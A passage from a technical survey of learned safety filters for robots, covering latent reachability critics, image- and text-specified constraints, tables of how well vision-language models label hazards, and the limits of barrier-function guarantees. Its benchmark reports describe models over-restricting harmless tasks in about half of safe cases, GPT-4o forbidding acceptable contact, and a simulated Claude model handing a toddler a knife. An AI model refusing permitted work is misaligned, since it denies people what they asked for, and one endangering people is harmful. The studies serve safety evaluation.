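Here L is the largest factor by which one time step can magnify the difference between two states, and γ is a discount factor just below 1, explained later in this section. The bound requires γL to be less than 1, so with the researchers' γ of 0.995, L must be below about 1.005. Contact can easily break this condition, since just catching the bag and just missing it soon lead to very different states. The researchers acknowledge that the assumptions may not hold in a latent space, so the theorem is better read as a reason to make g smooth than as a proof that the learned V is smooth.

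A penalty on steep slopes along the line between paired safe and failed latent states makes g smoother. This uses the same yes-or-no labels as before. In a car simulation, the largest change in g over one time step fell from 1.2 to 0.17 on average, with no loss of accuracy.

LatentCBF also changes the critic's training data by taking half of the sequences from the nominal policy. A critic trained only on the safest behaviour may have no examples of the arm grasping a bag, yet it has to evaluate grasps at run time. In a test without the nominal-policy sequences, the arm moved erratically and spilled sweets in 20% of trials.

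The hardware comparison used a policy that had learned both good and bad grasps, with 20 trials from each of three starting positions.

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled without lifting | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching filter | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier, ordinary classifier | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The rise from 38% to 80% is in completed tasks. The switching filter had already eliminated the spills, but it turned every one into a stall. The gain also varied by starting position. LatentCBF succeeded in all 20 trials from the start that always led to a spill without a filter, but in only 40% from a start where the policy varied its grasp. One of the three positions was safe even without a filter, so only 40 trials tested protection. A filter that allowed a spill in 7% of trials would still have about a 5% chance of allowing none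 in 40.

### Objects and constraint types chosen by a VLM

Both spill filters are trained with a single fixed constraint. In *Safe Manipulation via Task-Relevant Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Saxena, Bajcsy and Kroemer train one policy for many combinations of constraints and use GPT-4o to choose the combination. In their simulated task, an arm pulls a cereal box out from under another one and slides it across a cluttered table to a goal.

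The policy receives the positions and speeds of only a few objects, along with a number for each object's constraint type:

- No contact: the margin is the distance to the object minus a threshold.
- Soft contact: the margin is a speed limit minus the relative speed of the box and the object.
- Any contact: the object adds no constraint.

GPT-4o assigns the types once at the start. Every four time steps, it also looks at recent images and chooses which objects the policy should consider. The policy then carries out the whole task itself, so there is no separate nominal controller for it to correct. Its value function includes a second margin l, which is positive once the robot has reached its goal:

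V(s) = min { g(s), max { l(s), max over a of V(s′) } }

V is positive only if the robot can reach the goal without breaking a constraint on the way. (The learned version also discounts the future.)

In scenes with two fragile and three durable objects, the policy succeeded in 80.8% of runs when GPT-4o chose two objects to avoid. The success rate was 66.8% with a rule that chose the two nearest objects and updated the choice, and 91.6% with a rule that was always given the nearest fragile objects. With three fragile objects, the three rates fell to 63.0%, 54.8% and 69.1%, respectively.

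The benefit of choosing constraint types is less clear. In scenes with fragile, soft and durable objects, the policy succeeded in 57.2% of runs when GPT-4o chose both the objects and their types. When the system used the nearest objects instead, the success rate with GPT-4o's types was 51.8%, slightly below the 53.6% from treating every object as fragile. GPT-4o usually erred on the side of caution. In 73% of trials, it ruled out any contact with a plant pot, although Saxena and colleagues counted gentle contact as acceptable.

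The policy can enforce only the three constraint types it was trained on, and it needs exact object positions from the simulator. An instruction to keep a cup upright would require a fourth type, with its own margin and more training.

### An example image as the constraint

A picture can specify a failure that is awkward to describe. Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, let the user supply an image of what should not happen, such as chocolates in one corner of a table that the robot is sweeping. The encoder turns this image into a latent state z_c, and the margin depends on how similar the present state is to it:

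g(z; z_c) = −similarity(z, z_c) − δ

The similarity runs from −1 to 1. The cut-off δ sets how close a match counts as a failure.

Raw latent states are a poor basis for this comparison because two images can look alike overall even if the chocolates are in different places. Agrawal and colleagues therefore train a small network, the failure projector, to keep only the features that matter for the failure. In their car simulation, the target similarity between two positions d metres apart was 1 − d²/√2, with a floor of −1, so positions 0.5 m apart have a similarity of about 0.82. If failure means coming within 0.5 m, a projector that matched this target exactly would give δ ≈ −0.82. The margin would then be about 0.53 at 1 m and −0.11 at 0.3 m.

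Because the real projector is imperfect, Agrawal and colleagues set δ with conformal prediction, a method that chooses a cut-off from labelled examples. They collect pairs of images that a user would count as the same failure and compute −similarity for each pair. For a 90% detection rate with 1,000 pairs, δ is the 901st smallest value. A new matching pair then falls inside the failure set with probability at least 90% if it resembles the calibration pairs.

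During training, the system picks random images from the world model's data and treats each one as the failure to avoid. The critic and actor receive the constraint z_c as an extra input and learn to handle all of these constraints. At run time, supplying a new image changes the filter immediately.

This flexibility reduced accuracy somewhat in the car simulation. Averaged over 50 constraint images, AnySafe classified 8.2% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 4.1% for a latent filter trained on one fixed obstacle. Without the projector, the figure was 48.0%. AnySafe's actor kept the car safe from 92.4% of safe starting states, about the same as the fixed filter's 90.8%.

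On a real robot arm, the researchers recorded 30 sweeping motions that brought objects close to various forbidden regions, then replayed them through the filter. Under 2% of the measured distances fell below the threshold. For comparison, they trained three fixed filters for three regions. Given an image of objects between two of those regions, AnySafe detected the danger, but none of the fixed filters did.

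A constraint image does not identify which of its features make it a failure. A photograph of chocolates in a corner also shows a brush, an arm and the lighting. AnySafe responds to the chocolates because its projector learned from labels of object positions. If the user meant that the brush should stay out of the corner, this projector would not capture that constraint. Agrawal and colleagues also limit the method to images like those in the world model's training data, so it does not cover photographs of unfamiliar hazards.

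### A written constraint and the discounted update

A sentence can state more directly what matters. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) found that adding the sentence to the instruction for the robot's policy sometimes had no effect. When told not to hit or grasp any object, the VLA policy π0.5 still tried to grasp a bowl and repeatedly hit a box on the way. They therefore gave the sentence to a separate critic and actor.

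The critic learns by comparing its estimate Q(z, a) with the target

y = (1 − γ) g + γ min { g, max over a′ of Q(z′, a′) }

Here g is the current margin, and the maximum is the best score available after the next step. The discount factor γ makes repeated updates converge to a single answer, but it also makes distant failures count for less.

Suppose the margin is 0.4 and stays there until an unavoidable failure k steps later, after which it is −0.1 for good. The true value is −0.1 throughout. The discounted value is

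0.4 − 0.5γᵏ

With γ = 0.9, this is negative only when the failure is at most two steps away. The limit rises to 22 steps with γ = 0.99, or 1.1 seconds at 20 steps per second, and to about 2,200 steps with γ = 0.9999, which AnySafe reaches by the end of training. Tabbara and colleagues list γ = 0.5 for the start of training and 0.99 for later. So even a critic that had learned the discounted value perfectly could accept a state from which failure was certain.

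The latent state z comes from π0.5. The policy's vision-language part processes two camera views, the constraint and the arm's position together, and produces 968 vectors of 2,048 numbers each. Tabbara and colleagues average these into one vector. Averaging can blur details about where things are, so they also tried a layer that learns which vectors to emphasise. This layer made the filter more selective in one task, but it would have increased the storage needed for the training data from about 0.8 to 740 gigabytes.

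At each step, the filter works as follows:

1. If the nominal action's score is at least ε, the robot carries it out.
2. Otherwise, the filter samples 100 random variations of that action. In the stacking task, it also samples 100 actions from the actor.
3. It picks the sample closest to the nominal action among those that score above ε.
4. If no sample qualifies, it uses the actor's average action.

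The sampling keeps the robot closer to its task than switching straight to the safest action would. However, it was too slow for real-time control, so the simulator paused until each result was ready.

### Results on three tasks

All three tasks were simulated. In Safe Grab, the arm places a block in a goal region while avoiding one or two named objects, chosen from a milk box, a wine bottle and a book. In Safe Wipe, it wipes dirt off a table with the same objects around. In Stack Blocks, it stacks three or four coloured blocks in a given order, and the constraint specifies which block to grasp next.

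Tabbara and colleagues ran each method on the same 50 scenes. The "exact positions" filter received object positions and a code for the constraint from the simulator, while the "camera" filter received images and text.

| Measure | No filter | Exact positions | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Grab: collisions | 76% | 46% | 46% |
| Safe Grab: success | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Safe Wipe: collisions | 84% | 48% | 72% |
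| Safe Wipe: dirt removed | 62% | 8.6% | 6.4% |
| Three blocks: correct order | 0% | 82% | 80% |
| Three blocks: full stack | 0% | 48% | 52% |
| Four blocks: correct order | 0% | 94% | 64% |
| Four blocks: full stack | 0% | 14% | 0% |

With camera input, the filter reduced collisions in Safe Grab from 76% to 46%, but success fell from 100% to 40%. Success means only that the block reached its goal, even if the arm hit something on the way. Without a filter, every run succeeded, so the 24% without a collision were both safe and successful. The paper does not report how many filtered runs were both, so that share could be anywhere from 0 to 40%, and the filter may not have increased it.

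The exact-position filter had the same collision rate as the camera filter in Safe Grab, so poor vision cannot be the only cause of the remaining collisions. When two named objects stood close together, the filter often steered the arm away from one and into the other. Vision also caused problems because the cameras provided no depth, and an arm in front of an obstacle can look as if it is touching it. In many runs, the arm also hovered in front of an obstacle because the nominal controller kept following its fixed plan. In Safe Wipe, the camera filter prevented most of the useful work and reduced collisions from 84% to 72%, a difference of only six scenes.

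The block-stacking results test reaching a target rather than avoiding a hazard. The margin is positive only when the gripper is within about 5 cm of the named block, so the robot begins each stage inside the failure set. An exact safety value can never exceed the current margin, so no action should pass the filter until the gripper arrives. The 80% correct-order rate shows that the text can steer the arm to the right block, but it is little evidence that the filter can keep a robot out of danger.

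Training one filter for all constraints had mixed results compared with training one for each object. With camera input, the shared filter had fewer collisions in Safe Grab (46% versus 56%) but more in Safe Wipe (72% versus 58%).

### Named, unnamed and unfamiliar objects

A filter could reduce collisions by avoiding every object, without using the constraint sentence. To check for this, Tabbara and colleagues set up scenes with two objects, named only one in the constraint, and drove the arm towards each in turn. In Safe Grab, the arm touched the named object in 26% of runs and the unnamed one in 74%. In Safe Wipe, the rates were 38% and 56%. The constraint therefore affected which object the filter protected, especially in Safe Grab.

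Most of this selectivity disappeared with objects the filter had not seen in training: a moka pot, a yellow book and a white box. In Safe Grab, the arm touched the named object in 52% of runs and the unnamed one in 60%. If this test also used 50 scenes, the difference is four runs, too few to show that the filter distinguished between the objects. In Safe Wipe, contact rose to 56% for the named object and 70% for the unnamed one.

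With three blocks, the order was correct in 82% of runs with new colours, about the same as with familiar colours. When the researchers also replaced two of the three blocks with cylinders, the rate was 72%. With four blocks, new colours lowered the rate from 64% to 44%. π0.5's training data probably included similar colours and shapes, which may have helped the critic. Every constraint followed a fixed template such as "avoid the milk box", so these tests do not show how the filter would handle a free-form description or a new type of rule.

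### Why training used exact distances

The critic needs a margin for every state it trains on. For the avoidance tasks, the simulator supplied

g = distance from the arm to the nearest named object − 2 cm

The distance calculation includes the whole arm and anything it is holding. No VLM judged whether a state was dangerous, even for the filter with camera input. π0.5's language model only encoded the sentence and the images.

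Nakamura and colleagues suggested that VLMs could replace hand labelling of failures. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven models and found that even the best missed too many failures to define the failure set. Such mistakes would be hard to correct later. If a VLM labels contact with a wine bottle as safe, the critic learns a positive value for that contact, and the filter then allows it. A yes-or-no label also doesn't show how close the arm is to the bottle, whereas a distance changes gradually as the arm approaches.

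The 46% collision rate was therefore obtained with correct training margins. It measures how well a learned critic can enforce a constraint given as text, not how well the same critic would do with a VLM's judgments. Using exact distances also limits the method to constraints that a simulator can measure. For "don't spill the sweets", the designers would again need labels from people or a better model.

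### What an approximate value function loses

A positive value from an exact value function guarantees that the robot can stay safe. A learned value function can be positive where the true value is negative, and the filter then lets the robot continue into a state from which it cannot stay safe.

A value estimate that is too low everywhere can still give a valid filter if it never exceeds the margin and every state with a positive estimate has an action that leads to another such state. These conditions must hold at every state the robot can reach, but reinforcement learning reduces the average error on the states it samples, which can be small even when the error in a rare grasp is large.

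The allowance ε helps only if the errors have a known bound. If the estimate were never more than 0.3 too high, a cut-off of 0.3 would restore the guarantee. Nakamura and colleagues used 0.3 for the bag of sweets, but they had no proof that the errors stayed below it. AnySafe's calibration doesn't bound these errors either, because it covers only the similarity measure. Agrawal and colleagues assume that the additional error in the value function is small.

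Averaging over outcomes weakens the safety guarantee even if the learning is perfect. Suppose an action leads to a value of 0.5 with probability 90% and −1 with probability 10%. The expected value is 0.35, so the filter allows the action, although one time in ten the robot reaches a state where failure is unavoidable. A filter that guarded against the worst outcome would reject it.

Later steps cannot recover information that the encoder discards. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) notes that an encoder can become good at predicting its own next latent state while discarding every unstable part of the system's motion. If a securely held bag and a slipping one produce the same latent state, any value function will assign them the same value, and the filter must either stop the safe lift or allow the spill.

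## How often models misjudge hazards

Tabbara and colleagues trained their filter on exact distances because they did not trust a VLM to label failures. Their August 2026 test of eleven models measures how often such labels would be wrong.

They ran the VLA policy π0.5 without a filter in simulated tabletop scenes to collect images of failures. Each scene had a milk carton, a wine bottle and a book placed where the arm was likely to hit them, and 88.6% of the 5,000 recorded runs contained a violation. From these recordings, they drew 250 images of failures and 250 of safe states. They gave each model views from an outside camera and the robot's wrist camera, along with a constraint such as "avoid the wine bottle", and asked whether the image showed a failure.

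A state counted as a failure if the named object had toppled or was touching the arm, something the arm held, or something the arm had pushed. The correct answers came from the simulator's contact log. The table also includes a test on pairs of images and another on short clips.

| Model | Failures caught | Safe states passed | Pairs ranked correctly | Failing clips caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
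| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 56.4% | 95.2% | 57.8% | 37.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 91.2% | 65.2% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 55.2% | 77.6% | 51.2% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.2% | 94.8% | 52.6% | 6.9% |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 85.6% | 35.6% | 50.0% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.0% | 74.8% | 54.4% | 23.3% |
| Cosmos v3 Nano | 9.2% | 98.0% | 50.0% | 1.6% |
| RoboBrain2.5-8B | 1.6% | 100% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Cosmos v2-8b | 1.2% | 100% | 50.0% | 0% |
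| Cosmos v3 Super | 0% | 100% | 50.4% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 100% | 50.0% | 0% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which Google DeepMind (2026) released in April for use in robots, had the best overall accuracy. It caught 141 of the 250 failures and GPT-5.5 caught 132, a difference small enough to be due to chance, but GPT-5.5 raised nearly twice as many false alarms.

Overall accuracy is not very informative here, because a model can score 50% by calling every image safe, as Cosmos v3 Super did. A filter that took its failure set from this model would never intervene, because the set would be empty. RoboBrain2.0-32B had the opposite bias, catching the most failures but also flagging 64.4% of the safe states as unsafe.

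Some of the missed failures may be hard for anyone to see, because the recordings are only 256 pixels square and the simulator logs even a light touch. Tabbara and colleagues do not report how well people do on the same images.

### Pairs, clips and the object in the gripper

A model that cannot reliably classify a state as a failure might still be able to identify the safer of two states. Tabbara and colleagues tested this with 500 pairs of images. Half of the pairs showed a failure and a safe state. The rest showed either two safe states, where the right answer was the one with more distance from the named object, or two failures, where touching an object counted as less serious than toppling it. GPT-5.5 did best with 65.2%, and six of the eleven models scored within half a percentage point of guessing.

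Even perfect rankings would not be enough to build a margin function g. They show in which direction g should increase but not where it crosses zero, since the safer of two states may still be a failure.

The models did worse on short clips than on single images, although clips should help with events that a single image leaves unclear, such as a bottle starting to tip. Each clip had ten frames, about one second of motion, and counted as a failure if any frame did. The published rates imply that about 189 of the 276 clips were failures, so answering "failure" every time would have been right 68% of the time, compared with 54.7% for Gemini.

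The last test suggests one reason for these errors. Tabbara and colleagues asked the models which object the gripper was holding, if any, and which object was closest to it. Gemini answered the first question correctly 74.2% of the time and the second 73.0% of the time, while GPT-5.5 scored 46.0% and 52.2%. A model that fails to identify the held object is unlikely to detect that this object has touched the wine bottle.

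### Ten thousand states

Half of the test images showed failures, but most states a working robot encounters are safe. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 states are failures. At its test rates, Gemini would catch about 56 of these and miss 44. It would also flag 4.8% of the 9,900 safe states, or about 475, so only about one alarm in ten would be real.

If the robot checked one state per second, the 10,000 states would take just under three hours, with a false alarm every 21 seconds on average. Both kinds of error would probably come in bursts, because consecutive images look alike.

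An engineer can trade false alarms for missed failures, or the reverse. Suppose the model gives each state a danger score, and the system raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The models in the test also rated their confidence from 1 to 5, which could help produce such a score. Some safe states will score higher than some failures, so raising the threshold removes false alarms but also makes the system miss failures that score between the old and new thresholds.

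If we assume that the scores of safe states and of failures follow two bell curves of equal width, Gemini's measured rates put the centres of the curves 1.83 standard deviations apart. We can use this distance to make a rough estimate of the rates at any other threshold.

| Threshold | Failures caught | Failures missed | Safe states flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised until 1% of safe states are flagged | 31 | 69 | 99 |
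| As measured | 56 | 44 | 475 |
| Lowered until 90% of failures are caught | 90 | 10 | about 2,900 |

The filter treats each flagged state as part of the failure set. At the lowest threshold, it would keep the robot out of 29% of the states it could safely use, which may leave no path to the goal in a narrow hallway or on a crowded table. The highest threshold lets the robot move freely, but the filter then has no constraint against 69 of the 100 failures.

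Moving from the measured threshold to the lowest one adds about 72 false alarms for each additional failure caught. That might be worthwhile if the failure is a knife touching a child, but probably not if it is a nudged milk carton. Reducing both false alarms and missed failures at once requires a model that better distinguishes failures from non-failures.

### Knowing about a danger and seeing it

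To catch a failure, a model has to know that a kind of event is dangerous and see that it is happening. In Tabbara and colleagues' test, the constraint already specified what to avoid, so the errors were mostly failures to see that it was happening. The ASIMOV benchmarks, from researchers at Google DeepMind, test both abilities. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first, which was built from real scenes and hospital injury reports and contains 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions.

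Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, followed with the ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark and tested the leading models of September 2025 on it. One part of the benchmark describes 319 situations in words. In one of them, a three-year-old has a pill in his mouth from his grandmother's pill case, and the model has to pick the most likely injury from four options. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all scored above 90% on such questions, but the top score was 74% on questions about how a proposed action would change the risk.

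Another part uses 287 generated videos, each 5 to 10 seconds long, about a third of which show a realistic injury. Models recognised the risk less accurately than with text, by 27 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1, 40 points for GPT-5, and a smaller margin for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With video, a model has to find the important detail, such as a pill in a child's mouth, that a written description already picks out.

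Jindal and colleagues also asked for the last moment at which a robot could still have prevented the injury. In reachability terms, this is roughly when the scene enters the backward reachable tube. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average, and its answer was within half a second of the human one in 56% of the videos.

In the third part, the model is given the robot's physical limits in writing, for example that it cannot lift more than 20 kg, and has to point to the objects in an image that the robot may handle. The models broke the stated limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases, even though they only had to apply it to the picture. Smaller, faster models generally did worse across the benchmark, which is a problem for robots that have to run a model on board. More reasoning time and training both helped them. After training on only 200 examples with worked reasoning, one of Google's robotics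 models broke the limits less often than any other model in the comparison.

Newer models still often fail to perceive hazards that they can reason about in text. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, December 2026) tested five recent Claude models in six everyday situations, first in text and then in control of a simulated robot. In text, the models nearly always behaved safely. With the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so 30% is not an estimate of how often this would happen in a home.

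### Newer models and the opposite error

Other recent tests find models that are too cautious. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and other models in November 2026. Each model received an instruction with one image or a short sequence of images, and had to proceed, proceed under stated constraints, refuse or ask a question. With a sequence, it could also recover from a mistake or call a person.

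In the table, "hazards let through" is the share of cases in which the model simply proceeded when it should have refused, asked, added constraints or called someone. "Safe tasks restricted" is the share of harmless tasks in which it did anything other than proceed.

| Model | One image: hazards let through | One image: safe tasks restricted | Sequence: hazards let through | Sequence: safe tasks restricted |
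|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.6% | 49.2% | 3.4% | 42.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.5% | 41.7% | 7.0% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.7% | 52.7% | 1.8% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.7% | 1.9% | 23.2% | 47.4% |

This test and Tabbara and colleagues' both included GPT-5.5. In their test, it missed 47.2% of failures and flagged 8.8% of safe states. In this one, which used single images, it let 5.7% of hazards through and restricted 52.7% of safe tasks. The same model can therefore be too lax with one question and too strict with another, so an engineer has to measure its errors with the question and the kind of images that the robot will use.

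Part of the difference comes from the instruction, which often reveals the hazard. With single images, GPT-5.6 Sol made a fully correct decision in 50.3% of cases when given both the image and the instruction, 32.3% with the instruction alone, and 13.2% with the image alone. The scoring also favours caution on the hazardous cases, because refusing the whole task counts as avoiding the hazard, even if a simple constraint would have been enough.

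Proceeding under constraints is the response closest to what a safety filter needs. To get full marks, a model had to choose this response, identify the hazard, give a valid next action and name at least half of the constraints on the reference list. Going by the published error rates for sequences, Claude Opus 5.5 did all of this in about 51% of the cases that called for it, GPT-6 Astra in 48% and GPT-5.5 in 64%. These figures depend on generated images and on GPT-5's judgments of the explanations, although these matched human experts' judgments about 93% of the time.

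Gemini Robotics ER 2 is the successor to ER 1.6, the best model in Tabbara and colleagues' test. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, reported in July that the new model follows safety instructions and detects nearby people better than ER 1.6. It also identified the moment of a critical event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy. On the same day, Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe calls to a VLA policy and asks for human help when it is uncertain. The latest edition of ASIMOV, from November 2026, concerns deliberate attempts to manipulate a robot's model, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026).

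These results suggest that newer models detect more, but none of the tests repeats the question about failure images. The 56.4% figure therefore describes models from mid-2026, and the current rate could be much higher.

### Failures by stage

A complete system can also fail at grounding or enforcement. Ravichandran and colleagues traced each of CORE's failed trials to one stage. The other papers give less complete information. The table lists the relevant figures for each stage.

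| System | Judgment | Grounding | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santos and colleagues | A person names the hazard | Marked area was 0.83 to 4.04 times the true area in the living room | No violations in three scenes; one after a late command |
| Brunke and colleagues | Found 99% of the correct constraints; 60% of its answers were correct | No separate figure | 0% of time steps in violation |
| Feng and colleagues | 52 of 60 instructions parsed correctly, 8 answered with a question | Oversized zones stopped 5% of exclusion-zone runs | 3 violations in 110 runs, all stages together |
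| CORE, simulation | 2 of 60 trials failed | 1 of 60 failed | 0 of 60 failed |
| CORE, Spot robot | 1 of 30 trials failed | 3 of 30 failed | 0 of 30 failed |
| AlphaAdj | Scored a hospital bed above a human; no error rate | Obstacles come from geometry alone | Collisions in 0 of 8 settings with the cap, 2 of 8 without |
| AEGIS | No separate figure | No separate figure | Collisions in 22.1% of episodes (position only), all stages together |
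| KNOWS | No separate figure | No separate figure | Collisions in 27.4% of episodes with still obstacles, all stages together |
| CSF | Chose the intended rule in every unsafe case | Text supplied the scene description | Dangerous motion fell by 80 to 90% |
| Saxena and colleagues | 80.8% success with GPT-4o's choice of objects, 91.6% with the right ones supplied | Simulator supplied positions | No separate figure |
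| Tabbara and colleagues | A person names the object | Arm touched the named object in 26% of runs, an unnamed one in 74% | Collisions in 46% of Safe Grab runs |

The figures in a column can't be ranked against each other because they measure different things. Brunke and colleagues counted time steps, Ravichandran and colleagues counted trials, and the CSF figure is a reduction in fast, extended movements. If a robot spends one second of a 100-second run in a forbidden region, its violation rate is 1% by time steps, but the whole run counts as a failure by trials. Brunke and colleagues also scored the arm against their own model's constraints, whereas AEGIS and KNOWS were scored on collisions that the simulator recorded independently.

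The tests also vary in difficulty. The SafeLIBERO scenes used for AEGIS and KNOWS are designed with obstacles in the arm's way, while half of CORE's tasks had a safe route from the start. Where a person or the simulator supplied the answer for a stage, the table cannot show any errors for that stage, although a robot without that help would make some.

Comparisons within one experiment are more reliable, particularly when researchers replaced a single stage's output with the correct answer. CORE failed in one of 60 simulated trials when given the right rules, down from three. AEGIS still had a collision in 27.0% of episodes when researchers supplied the right obstacle. Better hazard judgment alone therefore probably helps a robot arm in a cluttered scene less than it helps a robot choosing a route across a floor.

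## Which guarantees remain

A filter's failure set comes from a model, a detector or a person, and any of them can be wrong. A reachability filter can still guarantee safety, but only under conditions it cannot enforce by itself.

### The conditional guarantee

Suppose the system updates the inferred failure set as new images or commands arrive, and computes a new value function V each time. The filter switches to the safest action whenever V falls to a small positive threshold. The robot then never enters the true failure set if:

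1. the inferred failure set always contains the true one,
2. the robot moves as the dynamics model predicts, with disturbances inside the assumed bound, and
3. after every update, the robot is outside the new backward reachable tube.

The proof covers the time between one update and the next, when V is a fixed function. The robot starts outside the tube, so V is positive. V changes continuously as the robot moves, so it must pass through the threshold before reaching zero, and the filter takes over there. If V starts below the threshold, the filter takes over immediately.

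While the robot follows the safest actions, V cannot fall, because V is the smallest future margin and the margins still to come are a subset of those it already covered. So V stays positive until the next update. The margin g is never smaller than V, so it is also positive, and the robot stays outside the inferred failure set and therefore outside the true one. The condition on updates ensures that the new V is positive at the next update, and the same argument then applies.

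The filter keeps the current V positive but does not control the next one. CORE's assumption about map updates is a version of this condition for a robot that can stop instantly.

A robot can stay safe while the inferred set is missing a hazard, provided that it does not reach the hazard before an update adds it and is outside the new tube at that update. If the set had to contain every hazard at all times, no robot could safely explore a building it had not seen.

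### How each condition can fail

A robot drives at 1 m/s towards a spill that the system has missed. It can brake at 1 m/s², so it needs 0.5 m to stop. If the nearest known obstacle is a wall 3 m beyond the spill's edge, V is still 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 m when the wheels reach the spill, and the filter does not intervene.

Du and Chan suggest treating a language model's mistakes as a bounded disturbance, so that small errors in its output cause correspondingly small errors in the robot's behaviour. They offer this as a design template, not a theorem, and call the lack of formal stability proofs the field's central open problem. The template suits a model that sets a 0.9 m buffer instead of the correct 1 m, but it is much less suitable when the model omits a spill, because the error in V can then be several metres.

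Suppose the system has mapped the spill correctly, but the floor is more slippery than the engineer assumed. The dynamics model allows for braking as weak as 0.8 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of 0.625 m. The real floor allows only 0.5 m/s², so the robot needs 1 m. It starts braking 0.625 m from the spill and stops 0.375 m inside it.

A hazard can also appear too late for the filter to guarantee avoidance. If someone drops a cup 0.4 m in front of the robot, the system may map the puddle immediately and still get V = 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 m. The robot is then already inside the new tube, even though the map and the model are both right. The command that Santos and colleagues gave after 12 seconds also came too late.

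### The extra condition for barrier functions

A barrier filter needs the same conditions, except that h must be positive instead of the position being outside the tube. At every safe state, there must also be an action within the motors' limits that satisfies the barrier rule. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (Kim, 2026) calls a function a candidate barrier if nobody has checked that it meets this requirement. If the filter's optimization problem has no solution at some state, the controller is undefined there and the safety claim no longer applies.

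Kim's extreme example is a robot that touches a wall while moving into it at the speed of light. Its distance to the wall is zero, not negative, so a barrier based on distance alone classifies the state as safe. A theorem that simply assumes a safe controller exists would also cover this robot.

The condition is easy to meet for a robot that sets its velocity directly, since it can stand still. Brunke and colleagues' arm and CORE's robot are both modeled this way. Kim argues that even a simple ban on certain positions would keep such robots from colliding with stationary objects, so experiments on them do not support claims about robots with inertia. CORE's record of no enforcement failures is therefore weak evidence about a heavier or faster machine.

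### Two hazards that are avoidable only separately

Filters that are each valid for one hazard may fail when combined. Suppose a robot drives along a corridor at 2 m/s. It can move sideways at up to 0.5 m/s but cannot slow down. Two long hazards begin 1.6 m ahead. A wet patch covers the floor from the right-hand wall to 0.2 m left of the robot's line, and loose cables cover it from the left-hand wall to 0.2 m right of that line.

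The robot arrives in 0.8 seconds, which is enough time to move 0.4 m sideways. It can avoid the wet patch only by turning left and the cables only by turning right, with 0.2 m to spare in each case. V is therefore 0.2 m for either hazard alone. Together the hazards cover the whole floor, and the robot's best possible margin is −0.2 m.

In general, V for the combined hazards is at most the smaller of the separate values. It can be lower because each separate value is computed as if the robot could steer to avoid that hazard alone. A designer who computed V for each hazard and then took the smaller value would get 0.2 m here and wrongly conclude that the robot was safe. Santos and colleagues avoid this error by combining the margin functions before they compute V.

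The same conflict leaves a CBF program without a solution. Let y be the robot's distance to the left of its original line, u its sideways speed to the left, and T the time until it reaches the hazards. Two suitable barriers are

h_wet = y + 0.5T − 0.2

h_cables = −y + 0.5T − 0.2

Each is the clearance left if the robot steers away from that hazard as hard as it can. Each is valid alone, because full steering keeps it constant. Both start at 0.2 m, and with α = 1 the barrier rules become

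wet patch: u ≥ 0.3

cables: u ≤ −0.3

No speed u satisfies both u − 0.3 ≥ 0 and −u − 0.3 ≥ 0. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames, 2025) defines constraints as compatible at a state if one action satisfies them all. Its test adds the constraints, using positive weights chosen to cancel the action. Here, weights of 1 give −0.6 ≥ 0, which is false, so the constraints are incompatible.

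Raising α only postpones the problem. With α = 3 the rules become u ≥ −0.1 and u ≤ 0.1, which allow the robot to drive straight on. About 0.07 seconds later the program again has no solution, and the robot still hits a hazard.

Cohen and colleagues prove that constraints can always be satisfied together if they keep each of several independently controllable quantities within its own range, such as a robot's position between two walls. Their result ignores motor limits. With those included, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) warns that the program may be solvable in only part of the state space. *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) proposes computing at every step how close the current constraints are to conflicting, and using a one-step prediction of that margin to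 choose the task command.

These conflicts make false alarms more harmful. An unnecessary constraint from a language model usually causes a detour, but it can also rule out the only action that satisfies the necessary constraints.

### Why softening a constraint removes its guarantee

Engineers can make the program solvable at every step by adding a slack variable s, which permits a violation at a price:

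minimise (u − u₀)² + p s²

subject to ḣ ≥ −αh − s

*Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) notes that this may weaken the safety guarantee. In the corridor, if each constraint has its own slack and the nominal controller steers straight ahead, the solution is u = 0 with a slack of 0.3 on each constraint, however large the penalty p is. The solver returns this as a valid answer, and the robot drives into the middle of both hazards.

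Softening can cause a violation even when the robot could have obeyed. Take a robot that sets its velocity directly and whose nominal controller drives it at a spill at 1 m/s. With h = d, α = 1 and p = 9, the filtered speed within a metre of the spill is

u = (1 + 9d)/10

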